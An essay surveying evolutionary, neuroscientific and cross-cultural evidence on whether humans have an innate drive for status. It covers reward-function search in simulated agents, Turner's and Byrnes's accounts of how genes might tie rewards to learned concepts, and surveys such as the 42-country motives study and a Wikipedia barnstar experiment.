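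Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a related result without assuming that the individual reasons badly. She lacks some information that natural selection has in effect recorded through her ancestors' survival, though she also has local information that it could not record. Under their assumptions, the best utility function can be offspring plus an extra value for each action. This extra value is larger where the inherited information is more precise than her own. An individual with this utility function would give up some expected offspring for more food.

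None of these models requires the valued outcome to be abstract. Rayo and Robson give the example that people with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other. Compatibility matters for their children's health, but people value the smell. Samuelson and Swinkels likewise explain temptation by options that reliably stimulate the senses. For example, a sizzling steak is harder to refuse than one in the freezer.

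### Searching for the best reward function

Computer simulations can search for useful rewards directly. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman evolved an inborn evaluation alongside learned behaviour. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues scored each agent's fitness over its whole lifetime, separately from its reward, and searched for the reward function that led a learning agent to the highest fitness.

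Their first agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening it. Each meal added one point of fitness. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on the state of the boxes. The best ones rewarded eating but also favoured the moment when a box was half open. Agents with the best function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best function based only on eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close again.

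In one variant, no food appeared during the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function still led it to open boxes during this time, so the agent learned the routes and was ready to eat when food appeared.

The second agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when it reached one. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. Agents rewarded only for eating averaged about one worm in 10,000 steps. They got stuck because they planned with a learned model that kept predicting worms where they had found them before. Agents that moved at random averaged 61 worms. Agents with the best reward function, which put most of its weight on actions the agent had not recently taken in that place, averaged 409.

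Singh and colleagues conclude that such rewards compensate for an agent's limitations. With a long enough life and a full view of an unchanging environment, the agent with the boxes could have learned the best behaviour from a reward for eating alone. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, who used different methods.

The search could not have discovered a goal like being respected, because the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on. But the worm experiment did produce a somewhat abstract reward, for doing something the agent had not recently done in the same place. This reward applies in any maze and doesn't depend on a particular sight, taste or sound. The agent could pursue it because it could compute the reward from a simple internal record of its past actions. There is no equally obvious record from which an agent could compute whether it is respected.

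### When one cue is not enough

Tracking a property through many cues takes more resources than relying on one, so why selection would favour it still needs explaining. Kim Sterelny addresses this in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), a book on the evolution of cognition. Spurrett (2015) summarises and criticises the book in *The Natural History of Desire*. Sterelny starts with animals that respond to one cue in one way. A cockroach, for example, runs when hairs at the rear of its body detect a gust of air, which usually means that something is about to strike. He calls an environment transparent when such simple cues are reliable.

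In other environments, the same important fact can produce many different cues, or other animals can profit by faking them. Some predators copy the flashes fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that respond. Sterelny argues that if the benefits of better discrimination outweigh its drawbacks, selection will favour combining several cues. His example is the reed warbler, which must tell its own eggs from a cuckoo's. It uses an egg's size, colour and shape, when the egg appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest.

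Sterelny meant this as an account of belief and denied that it extends to motivation. Thirst is a signal from one part of the body to another, and deceptive signals between them would benefit neither. Selection should therefore make such signals clear and reliable, so the animal has little need for a more elaborate representation of what it wants.

Spurrett replies that the inside of a body can be only so transparent, and that an animal also gains by tracking the value of external things. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, argues that even a basic drive can have an external target. On his view, the male sex drive aims at impregnating the female, not just at lowering some hormone level. The example will convince only those who already accept his theory of desire.

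Sterelny's reason for the exception doesn't apply to status, though. Whether a person is respected depends on what other people think, and they may have reasons to hide it. A trader can smile at a man he despises to get a better price for a goat. Someone who valued only smiles would be in much the same position as the firefly.

### Does status meet the conditions?

If these accounts are right, selection should favour an abstract target over a sense-level cue when:

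- the target affects the number of descendants in the same direction for many generations;
- individuals cannot learn this effect in time, and would not pursue the target enough as a means to things they already value;
- its concrete forms change too fast, or others fake them too easily, for a few fixed cues to serve;
- individuals can still learn to recognise the target, and genes can attach a value to it.

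Sweetness shows what happens when the third condition fails. Before artificial sweeteners, a sweet taste was a good enough sign of energy that a more abstract goal would have brought little advantage.

The economists say little about status. Robson thought in 2001 that the concern with status very plausibly had a biological origin, but that nobody had yet treated the idea definitively. Rayo and Robson include prestige among the things people want for their own sake, but they took it from another writer's list and did not derive it.

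Status plausibly meets the first condition if respected people in ancestral bands generally received more help, food or mates, whether they earned respect by hunting or by healing. An effect as small as the one in the meat-sharing example would have been enough if it lasted.

The second condition is more doubtful. A young man can see that neighbours bring food to a respected hunter who falls ill, so he may seek status for that benefit without having an inborn drive for it. In a footnote, Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people may understand their social structure better than the risks of hunting. If so, their model gives less reason to expect an inborn value for status than for food. However, the young man can hardly observe how his reputation will affect his grandchildren.

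Social mistakes also tend to be more like bad mushrooms than snakes, because people are usually snubbed long before they are ruined. That seems to favour learning over an inborn drive. But people learn to avoid a bad mushroom only because nausea is already unpleasant, and a snub must also be unpleasant for some reason. People may be born disliking snubs, or they may have lost help after earlier ones. Even an inborn dislike of snubs would be narrower than a drive for status.

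What earns respect varies a great deal, but this is the kind of local information that Robson's forager uses to find berries. Selection could leave her to discover it, and could attach value only to the signs of respect, such as attention, deference and a friendly tone. If those signs were much the same everywhere and hard to fake, a short list of them would be enough, and the variety of careers and hobbies that Tyre describes would give no reason to expect an abstract target.

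The main reasons to expect an abstract target are therefore that people deceive each other and that signs of respect differ between groups. If flattery was common and harmful in ancestral bands, people who combined many cues would have had an advantage over people who responded only to smiles. But they might have used the combined cues only to judge who respected them, while still finding the smile itself rewarding. They would then know that a flatterer was insincere and enjoy the flattery just as much.

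## How could genes attach a drive to a concept the brain has yet to learn?

Even if selection would have favoured people who wanted respect itself, genes still had to build brains that could form that want. A newborn has no concept of respect. She acquires one over several years, and it depends on the language and customs she grows up with, so her genes cannot contain a copy of it.

### A concept with no fixed address

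In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner compared this difficulty to that of an engineer who wants to build an AI system that values trees. The system will learn what trees are during training, so she might plan to reward it according to the number of trees in its world model. But before training she can't know which of the network's circuits will encode trees, or in what form, so she can't write a program that counts those trees.

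Turner argues that the same obstacle applies to genes. Human concepts probably form in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and he thinks its connections probably start out random. The neurons that encode death in one person may therefore encode something different in another. Genes could not build a circuit that fires whenever somebody thinks about death, because they could not specify where to connect it. They can, however, specify a connection to the nerve cells of the retina, which are in the same place in everybody, so an inborn detector for cute faces is possible.

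Turner lists thoughts that he says no inborn circuit could detect, including thoughts about family, cheating on a partner and seeking power, and the belief that somebody else has higher status. If he is right, genes cannot have wired the concept of status directly to reward. But they could still influence what people come to want, just as an engineer influences a trained network by choosing its training data.

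Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: engineers can overcome the obstacle in AI systems, as evolution did in brains; evolution overcame it by a method that engineers can't copy; or genes can't directly detect most of the thoughts that interest us. He argues for the third.

Concepts might nevertheless end up in predictable places. The first visual area of the cortex detects edges, a later one detects shapes, and the neurons for "person" might always end up in the same position relative to these. Turner replies that the cortex of somebody born blind develops very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual position would not connect to that person's concept of people. People born blind do care about others, which they would not if caring depended on such a circuit.

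This argument is weaker than it seems. Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe reported in 2009 that adults born blind used the same brain regions as sighted adults when thinking about other people's beliefs, so the rough location of some social thinking doesn't depend on sight. But Turner's obstacle remains within each region, which contains millions of neurons. A circuit connected to the right region would still have to distinguish "she respects me" from "she owes me money".

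Turner first put the chance that evolution had built a detector for thoughts about other people at under 4 per cent. After talking with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he gave an 8 per cent chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought. Later in 2022 he lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s debate about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but other researchers traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. In 2024 Turner raised the figure to 30 per cent after learning of gradient routing, a way of training chosen parts of a neural network on chosen data, so that engineers know roughly where in the network a capability will end up. Genes might route learning within the cortex in a similar way, although Turner says it isn't clear that they do.

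### Finding a concept without knowing where it is

A circuit could also locate a concept by what activates it. One commenter imagined genes that encode a few pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, connect reward to whichever neurons respond most strongly to those pictures. Genes surely don't store pictures, but the principle is sound, and bodies also use it to grow blood vessels. Tissue that lacks oxygen releases a chemical that attracts growing vessels, so no gene has to specify the position of each capillary.

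In filial imprinting, the well-studied process by which young birds become attached to a parent, a crude inborn preference guides learning to the right target. A newly hatched chick approaches conspicuous moving objects, soon recognises the one it has been following, and then prefers it to others. In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks that had never seen a hen developed a preference for objects with a head and neck. Damage to one region of the forebrain removed what chicks had learned about a particular object but left this inborn preference intact. The preference makes a chick more likely to follow a hen than a swaying bush, and a separate system then learns what that hen looks like.

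Through imprinting, chicks become attached to an individual that their genes could not describe. They also become attached to a moving box if an experimenter shows them nothing else, so whether they learn the right target depends on the cue and their surroundings. A hen looks much the same from week to week, but respect has no particular appearance, so imprinting doesn't establish that the same method would work for respect.

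Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner overlooked how much machinery was already in place when the cortex evolved. Organisms without neurons find food, avoid danger and reproduce. Growing an elephant from a single cell requires regulatory circuits with complicated goals. On Kulveit's account, evolution connected the cortex to these older circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict bodily signals such as hunger and fear, so its concepts are tied to those signals from the start. When someone just thinks about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, the thought triggers the old fear response, and they plan to avoid him.

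Turner accepted that he should have discussed the older circuits. But he asked how anyone knows that those circuits give genes access to abstract concepts, and he didn't see how bodily signals would make love of family easier to build. Kulveit's reply works well for food, because hunger is a bodily signal. For status, it works only if the body has some inborn reaction to being respected, and that reaction would still need an explanation.

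### Does heritability answer the argument?

Turner and Quintin Pope used the argument to support shard theory, the theory that human values are learned from crude inborn rewards. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that the theory gives genes too small a role. Differences in people's values are partly heritable. If learning took over after birth, heritability should fall as people age, but for behavioural traits it tends to rise. Brain scans also show genetic influence on every part of the brain, including the cortex. Miller added that spines evolved because genes that built slightly better ones spread, a process that didn't require scanning a finished spine.

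Byrnes replied that he would expect rising heritability if people inherit different reward functions. A girl may be born with a temperament that would make authoritarian politics appealing, but may not hear the arguments for it during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and gradually finds the opinions and ways of life that suit her. He also accepts that genes lay out the large-scale wiring of the cortex, and claims only that its detailed content is learned. Pope, who guesses that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, said that shard theory concerns how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular level of heritability.

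The replies seem right about heritability, which measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences. A taste for jazz could be heritable because hearing and temperament are, even if nobody is born with a detector for jazz. Conversely, an innate drive for status that everyone had to the same degree would have zero heritability. The comparison with the spine has a similar weakness, because a vertebra does not have to connect to something whose position depends on learning. Miller's evidence makes a strictly blank slate implausible, but it does not show how a learned concept could come to trigger a reward.

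### From a friendly face to a reward

Byrnes shares Turner's premise and tries to explain how evolution overcame the obstacle. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. One consists of the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and a few other areas, which learn from scratch during life. The other contains the reward function and is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain. Genes specify their circuits in detail. Byrnes keeps this division in the paper's 2026 preprint and still describes the account as a sketch.

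The problem is how the inborn part of the brain gets information from the part that learns. Suppose a girl hears from a friend that a boy she admires thinks she is funny. The sentence would sound almost the same with another boy's name in it, but she would react differently, even though her hypothalamus has no concept of either boy.

Byrnes begins with inborn detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. He is confident that these exist because almost all animals have inborn behaviours, such as mating and parenting, that they direct only at their own species. He proposes that all the detectors switch on a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". No experiment has located this signal, and he only guesses that it lies in the medial preoptic hypothalamus.

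The next component is a group of cells that learn from the detectors, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors. When a large spider runs across the floor, an inborn circuit produces a jolt of alarm. The predictors receive signals from the cortex and learn which of them accompany the alarm. Later, the word "spider" is enough to trigger the alarm. His account thus avoids Turner's obstacle. Genes don't have to specify where the concept of a spider will form, because a predictor can receive many cortical signals and experience determines which ones matter. Byrnes calls both this part of his account and the inborn detectors "rock-solid". He places most of the predictors in the striatum and amygdala.

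A predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. If a woman is daydreaming about a concert when a spider appears, she might come to fear concerts. Byrnes suggests that the inborn circuit prevents this by pulling her attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while she attends to what she sees. In a discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic asked why somebody who sees a spider land on an exercise bike doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes answered that she does, but too weakly to notice, and that the fear fades after she meets a few harmless bikes. If spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places, she would notice the fear.

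Byrnes then needs a way for the brain to register what somebody else is feeling. His explanation, which he holds with less confidence, has these steps:

1. A child feels pleasure, and her cortex forms a concept of pleasure from the bodily sensations.
2. She notices that pleasure goes with smiling, so the two concepts become linked.
3. While she attends to her own body, a predictor learns that the concept of pleasure goes with the inborn pleasure signal.
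4. She sees her brother smile. The "person" signal briefly withdraws her attention from her own body, so his smile can activate the concept of pleasure even if she feels none. The predictor responds, and her hypothalamus receives a signal that somebody else seems pleased.

The predictor does not learn during the last step. If it did, the link would soon disappear, because her brother's smile doesn't reliably coincide with pleasure in her own body. The whole event lasts a fraction of a second, so she need not consciously imagine being her brother.

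Another commenter thought "I'm happy" and "she's happy" might have too little in common for this to work, and proposed that people instead have inborn reactions to facial expressions. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This is some evidence against a mechanism that depends on faces alone, but he offered it as an impression, and an inborn reaction to tones of voice would explain those intuitions equally well.

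### Approval Reward

The remaining part of the account converts somebody else's apparent feelings into a reward. Byrnes describes a circuit that amounts roughly to

reward ≈ a × f × p,

where p is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The term a is the momentary arousal that the encounter produces, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. If a friend is in pain, p is negative and f is positive, so the result is unpleasant. If an enemy is in pain, both are negative and the result is pleasant, which would explain spite.

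The same circuit would also make people want to be admired. When a teacher looks up from a girl's essay, meets her eye and smiles, the eye contact strongly activates the girl's person detectors. The teacher is usually thinking about her at that moment. So although the circuit responds only to the teacher's apparent pleasure, it responds most strongly when that pleasure concerns the girl, and she learns that it is good when people think well of her. Byrnes calls this kind of reward Approval Reward.

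The arousal term explains why some people's approval matters more than others'. Byrnes reports that his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but barely cared that a four-year-old idolised him. Byrnes earlier proposed that people want admiration from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone they feel is important to them in an encounter, including a boss they only mildly like.

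There is much less neural evidence for this part. Neuroscientists have found groups of cells in the hypothalamus for hunger and for fullness that inhibit each other. Byrnes expects a similar pair for friend and enemy, but nobody has identified one. He cites experiments in which rats chose a path in a maze that benefited another rat, and freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. He notes that a simpler mechanism could explain this behavior, such as an inborn liking for the squeak of a happy rat. He calls the circuit itself speculative and, at best, oversimplified.

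Approval Reward must also work without face-to-face contact. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) explains how, again using the example of a spider. The reward function can detect a spider in view, but it cannot directly detect one that has crawled behind the sofa. If spiders were unpleasant only when visible, people would learn to shut their eyes. Byrnes therefore thinks that the predictors feed into the reward function, so that believing that a spider is there is also unpleasant. In the same way, a man who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets a reward at that moment, even if he is alone.

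Byrnes thinks that people also reward themselves by briefly imagining how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day, though that figure is a guess. If he is roughly right, a person can pursue approval almost constantly while alone. Online approval would work similarly, because votes and friendly replies have enough in common with the pleased faces a person saw earlier in life to activate the same predictors.

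It is less clear why people would keep enjoying online approval. Harmless encounters with exercise bikes remove a fear of them, so years of votes without a visible smile might be expected to make people stop caring about votes. Perhaps face-to-face contact in the rest of their lives maintains the link, or perhaps the predictor doesn't learn while they look at a screen of text. If the first explanation is right, someone with almost no in-person contact would gradually stop enjoying online praise.

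### Does Bob have a concept of status?

Byrnes gives the example of Bob, a boy who at lunch wants to sit at the popular table and at dinner wants to be a film star. Each time, Bob's cortex imagines the outcome, and circuits in his hypothalamus or brainstem mark it as desirable. He can plan intelligently for both without knowing the word "status".

Byrnes compares him with a caveman called Oog who sometimes wants meat and sometimes vegetables. Even if eating meat and eating vegetables were as unrelated in Oog's language as eating and dancing are in English, he would still reliably seek food.

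Tyre answered that he meant an intuitive concept that people learn during development, not one they could put into words. Byrnes later suggested that he and Tyre had been using "concept" differently. It can mean something that a particular brain represents, or a pattern in the world that an observer can identify whether or not that brain represents it. Approval Reward would produce the second kind of concept, a pattern in what Bob pursues, even if his brain didn't represent it.

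The two accounts predict much the same behaviour in ordinary life. Bob knows that audiences admire film stars, so he can plan a career in film whether his drive is attached to status or to the prospect of people feeling good about him. The predictions differ when someone can have respect without the feeling of approval, or the reverse. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to diverge from status in some conditions, for example if people become addicted to flattering digital companions.

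He also thinks status-seeking is more than one drive. He proposes a separate reward for being feared, which leads people to seek dominance, with a parallel circuit that responds when someone else seems frightened or submissive.

### Why the method fails for genetic fitness

Byrnes's mechanism depends on two coincidences. The hypothalamus already has a signal for a person's own pleasure, and the cortex uses overlapping concepts for her own pleasure and other people's. A predictor that has learned from her own pleasure can therefore respond to the thought of someone else's. The mechanism doesn't work when she imagines her neighbour looking at a saxophone, because the hypothalamus has no signal for saxophones.

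The brain has no inborn signal for inclusive genetic fitness, and Byrnes points out that a person would be dead before anybody could observe her fitness. Without that signal, a predictor in the brain would have nothing to learn from. She might come to understand fitness as an adult by reading biology, but no inborn reaction would ever have accompanied the concept.

So Tyre may be right that evolution can direct a motivation at something more abstract than a taste or smooth skin, but the target must share something with an event that an inborn circuit already detects. Other people's good opinion meets this condition, though most abstract concepts probably don't.

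### Status as influence over the future

Jacob Cannell's suggestion that status is a proxy for empowerment avoids the problem of locating a concept in a different way. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics define empowerment as the amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its own future observations. In the simplest case, where each action has a certain outcome, it is

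E = log₂ N,

where N is the number of distinguishable outcomes that the agent can bring about within some period. A villager whom everybody ignores might be able to bring about four outcomes by tomorrow evening. If she were respected enough for others to help her, she might be able to bring about 32, and her empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 5.

A brain could in principle calculate this from whatever world model it had learned, without identifying any particular concept in it. Genes would need to specify only the calculation. Death would rate very badly because a dead person can't bring anything about, so people wouldn't need an inborn fear of death to avoid it. Respect would rate well in any society where it brought help.

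The main difficulty is the calculation, because a person can take so many actions over a year that no brain could count the outcomes. The brain would need approximations, and these might be proxies of the usual kind. The account also doesn't easily explain why people want respect that brings no influence. A dying poet who hopes that strangers will admire her work can't expect their admiration to give her more choices. Cannell could answer that she learned to value admiration while it was still useful, but then she now wants admiration rather than influence.

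Byrnes disagrees with Cannell and suggests that sociopaths have little physiological arousal, which would weaken both sympathy and Approval Reward but leave hunger at its normal strength. If sociopaths care as much as anybody about influence but little about being liked, that would be evidence that the two motivations are separate. However, sociopathy is diagnosed partly from callous behaviour, so the diagnosis is poor evidence about what causes that behaviour.

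### Findings that would decide between the accounts

Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem cells that detect faces, tracing where their signals go, and testing each destination as a candidate for the "person" signal. He thinks a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which would make the search easier, is possible within years. If researchers found the circuit he proposes in a social animal and switched it off, the animal should become less interested in both helping companions and receiving their friendly attention. Under Cannell's account, there is no reason to expect the two to weaken together, and the animal would still seek a position of influence.

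Researchers would contradict Turner if they found cells, in the same place in every individual, that responded to another animal's higher status whatever the cue, before the individual had any chance to learn the cues. If the cells responded only after such learning, they could just be the kind of predictors Byrnes describes.

The order in which children develop these motives could also help distinguish Byrnes's account from the view that respect is only a means to influence. Byrnes's account implies that approval is rewarding first in person and only later when a child imagines it or hears about it. If respect is only a means to influence, children should start to want it when they understand what it brings, and lose interest in admirers who can do nothing for them. Infants who work for a stranger's smile would support Byrnes only weakly, because smiles have usually come with food and comfort.

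To test the disagreement about Bob, researchers could record activity in his cortex while he imagined sitting at the popular table and then being a star. The two thoughts would certainly share some activity, because both are pleasant and involve other people. Researchers would need to find a shared pattern that also appeared when he thought about the status of somebody he didn't care about, but not when he thought about pleasant company. If disrupting that pattern made both the table and stardom less attractive to him, but he still enjoyed his friends' company, Tyre's intuitive concept would exist in Bob's brain and not only in an observer's description of him.

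## Do people seek status in every society, by whatever standard is local?

If evolution gave people a drive for status, people in every society should want respect and should learn what earns it there. These two predictions need different evidence, because a survey can show that people in Senegal and Spain both care about status without showing whether they would change their behaviour to suit a new standard.

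### What makes a motive fundamental

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews research from psychology, anthropology, economics and several other fields. It defines status in advance as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, and excludes studies of dominance, power and popularity. It calls a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, and if the motive produces a wide range of goal-directed behaviour, doesn't derive from another motive, and appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria.

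Many studies link status to well-being. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose status was one standard deviation higher reported well-being about 0.45 standard deviations higher. When business students left university for jobs, their well-being rose or fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need. However, the survey measured respect partly by asking whether people felt proud of something, and people can feel proud without being respected.

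The evidence on behaviour is more useful because some of it concerns local standards. Employees in the United States said they try to win a supervisor's respect by seeming competent, for example by displaying their awards. Employees in Latin America more often said they try to seem warm, for example by helping colleagues with personal problems outside working hours. In one experiment, participants who imagined starting a job with good prospects of promotion rated their intelligence and teamwork more highly than a control group did, but not their athletic or artistic ability. A drive for status that followed the local standard would produce this result, but imagining an office job might make anyone think about office skills.

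The review tests whether the desire for status derives from another motive, but it considers only the need to belong. Status still predicted well-being after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt, which is good evidence that people don't want respect only to be liked. They may still want it for the influence it brings. Anderson and colleagues expect that the rewards of high status would produce a strong and widespread desire for it even without an evolved drive, so a motive can be fundamental in their sense without being innate.

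### A survey in 42 countries

*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 15,915 people about status, family, mating, safety and other concerns. Respondents rated six statements about status, including "I do things to ensure that I don't lose the status I have", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Between 2016 and 2019, the average score for seeking status across 32 countries was 4.60, where 4 is neutral. National averages ranged from 3.76 in Spain to 5.81 in Senegal, and only Spain, Chile and Peru fell below neutral. Caring for family scored higher overall, at 5.66, and looking for a mate scored lower, at 3.41. The low score for looking for a mate isn't usually taken as evidence that humans lack an evolved interest in mating, so the moderate score for status is also poor evidence about whether that drive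 is innate.

The gap between Spain and Senegal is large, nearly 1.8 times the standard deviation among all respondents. The Senegalese may have been more willing to agree with survey statements in general, but they had the lowest average of any country on a scale that measured how much people valued time alone and independence from their friends.

Differences between samples probably explain part of the spread. The researchers recruited whoever was convenient, including students and paid online workers, and the average age in these years was 24. When they surveyed new samples in 2020, the average for status fell from 4.37 to 3.70 in the United States and rose from 3.76 to 4.26 in Spain, while Senegal's barely changed. The pandemic may have altered people's concerns, but shifts this large are a reason not to rank countries by a single survey.

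### Shared standards and local ones

Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Status Criteria*, studied what earns status, not how much people want it. They asked 2,751 people in 14 countries, including Brazil, Eritrea, Japan, Poland and Zimbabwe, to rate from −4 to +4 how acts, traits and events would affect someone's status and reputation among their peers. The full list had 240 items.

Being a trusted member of the group raised status most, with an average of 3.05, followed by being intelligent. Kindness, bravery, hard work and wide knowledge also scored highly. Being known as a thief lowered status most, at −3.30, and being dirty came next. Separate groups of Americans rated the same items, and their ratings correlated with those from each country at between 0.73 and 0.95. This is strong agreement, but most participants were in their early twenties, and young people who attended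 similar schools and watched similar films might agree more than their grandparents would.

Some standards were more local. A Chinese collaborator suggested adding items about having a son or a daughter, because a son might raise status more in China. Standards also differed by sex. Being able to drink more alcohol than one's peers slightly raised a man's status but severely lowered a woman's.

Whether a standard counts as local depends on how broadly researchers describe it. Buss and colleagues point out that Canadians may admire hockey players, Europeans footballers, and some Amazonian peoples the winners of chest-pounding duels, yet all three could be admiring athletic ability or physical strength. They say that choosing the right level of description is important but difficult. Researchers who choose it after seeing the results can make almost any standard look universal.

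Redhead and Power (2022), in *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans*, attribute some of the variation in what earns status to how people make a living. Skill earns status where people depend on hunting, and wealth earns it where they depend on herds or land. But they think other standards may be arbitrary conventions that people learn from one another, like which side of the road to drive on. An artist's status, for instance, depends on what her culture happens to value in art.

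The shared standards are a problem for the claim that people pursue status itself. If bravery, generosity and trustworthiness earned respect throughout human evolution, selection could have made each of them attractive separately, as a proxy for status. A woman might then want to be brave and generous without wanting respect, and her behavior would still raise her status in every country. Arbitrary and recent standards are better evidence for a drive aimed at respect, because selection can't have produced a separate taste for each of them.

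Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2023), in *Status-impact assessment*, propose that people may inherit rough expectations about what earns status, such as useful skills and valuable possessions, and then adjust them to their surroundings. A programmer, for example, would learn to count coding as a useful skill. To study how well people know the local standard, Durkee and colleagues asked 815 people in India and 822 in the United States how 40 acts, traits and events would affect their status among people their own age. In both countries, those who cared more about status gave answers closer to their country's average.

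A drive that directed people's attention to the local standard would produce this result. But Durkee and colleagues note that it could also arise if people who understood the standard succeeded more often and therefore came to care more about status.

### One drive or two?

High rank can rest on respect or on fear. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that prestige began with learning from others. A young hunter had an advantage if he could copy the best hunter in camp, and staying close helped him do so. So people evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to those worth learning from, and newcomers could then work out whom to copy by seeing who received this deference. The theory explains more directly why people give respect than why they want it. Still, once deference brought favours, a desire to receive it could have evolved too.

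Dominance is much older than prestige. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, report that infants of 6 to 10 months already expect a bigger or stronger character to get its way. Adults approach and admire prestigious people but fear and avoid dominant ones. Dominant people tend to tilt their heads down, while prestigious people tend to tilt theirs up and smile. In several studies of real groups, members' ratings of one another's dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.12 and 0.17.

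Researchers disagree about how much dominance matters for status among humans. Durkee and others found in 2020, using questionnaires in several countries, that the ability to harm people added little or nothing to status after accounting for the ability to benefit people. Zeng and colleagues reply that the questionnaire's wording favoured prestige, and that some translations used a word for "prestige" to describe the outcome. This seems a serious flaw, because respondents would naturally deny that a bully has prestige.

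It matters for Tyre's claim whether people have a single drive for rank or separate drives for respect and dominance. A single drive would have a very abstract target, high rank by any means, so being feared should satisfy a man about as much as being respected. Separate drives could each depend on a simpler reward, as in Byrnes's account, where one reward responds to other people's pleasure and another to their fear. A man who was feared but not respected would then still want respect.

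The evidence that prestige and dominance are distinct kinds of rank doesn't settle whether people have a separate motive for each, because people can act on one motive in two ways. Zeng and colleagues describe a study of German children aged 8 to 11 who played in pairs with one attractive toy. Some got more time with it by helping or giving advice, and others by pushing and grabbing, but all presumably wanted the toy. Brain imaging hasn't settled the question either. According to the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), almost no imaging study has separated freely given deference from rank in general. *Dominance meets competence* (2026) encourages researchers to look beyond a fixed set of motives and ask when groups benefit from a dominant leader, such as when they face an outside threat.

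### Societies that punish ambition

Many foraging societies seem at first to be counterexamples, because their members work hard to prevent anyone from rising above the rest. In accounts collected by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm and summarised by Zeng and colleagues, the group first criticises and ridicules a domineering person, may then exclude him, and in extreme cases kills him. Giving orders or taking too much when sharing food can provoke a response. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari belittled a hunter's kill however large it was, and expected him to do the same, so that he wouldn't become arrogant.

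Boehm thought that these people have the same desire for rank as everybody else, but that the group suppresses it. This is plausible, since a camp would hardly need to keep ridiculing behaviour that tempted nobody. But the group mostly punishes attempts to dominate, so the punishments are better evidence of a drive for dominance than of a drive for respect.

Respect persists in societies without coercive authority. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, no man can compel another to obey, but some have more informal influence than others. *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers* argues that the social support that comes with status helps people through hard times. A Tsimane' man therefore has something to gain from respect, whether or not he wants it for its own sake.

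If modesty earns respect, a modest Ju/'hoansi hunter may be seeking status by the local standard. Boasting and modesty would then both count as status-seeking, but we could still test the theory. A hunter who is modest to earn respect should be more modest in front of the camp than with his wife, and should boast more if he moves to a town where people admire boasting.

People who seem to want status tend to receive less of it in modern workplaces too. In Choi and Anderson's *Be careful what you wish for* (2024), employees rated how much each coworker seemed to want status and how much status they gave that coworker. Coworkers rated one standard deviation higher on wanting status received 0.12 standard deviations less of it in one study and 0.14 less in another. In the larger study, the penalty was stronger for women than for men. In an experiment, participants read about a pleasant, hard-working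 colleague and gave the colleague less status if they read that the colleague behaved this way out of a desire for status. This seems to be mainly because people regard those who want status as selfish.

These effects are small, but they make it harder to interpret people who say they don't care about rank. If scores in the 42-country survey followed a bell curve, about 30 per cent of respondents in the years before the pandemic would have scored below neutral on status. Some may have little desire for respect. Others may hide the desire, as Choi and Anderson report people often do, or may have stopped competing because they expected to lose. Surveys can't separate these groups, but observing how people react to a public insult might.

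The penalty for visible ambition also helps test what status seekers want. We would expect a person who wants respect to hide her ambition once she understands that showing it makes others respect her less. If she still boasts about her job title after that, she may be attached to the title itself, or she may simply be bad at hiding what she wants.

### Awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is unlike any group in which humans evolved. Its editors mostly use pseudonyms, never meet and receive no pay. But they can give one another a "barnstar", a small picture with a message of thanks that appears on the recipient's public user page.

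Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt published an experiment with these awards in 2012. They chose 200 editors from the most productive 1 per cent who had never received a barnstar, and gave one to a random half. Over the next 90 days, the editors with an award were about 60 per cent more productive than the other half. They were also six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other people, so part of the extra work may have been a response to those later awards.

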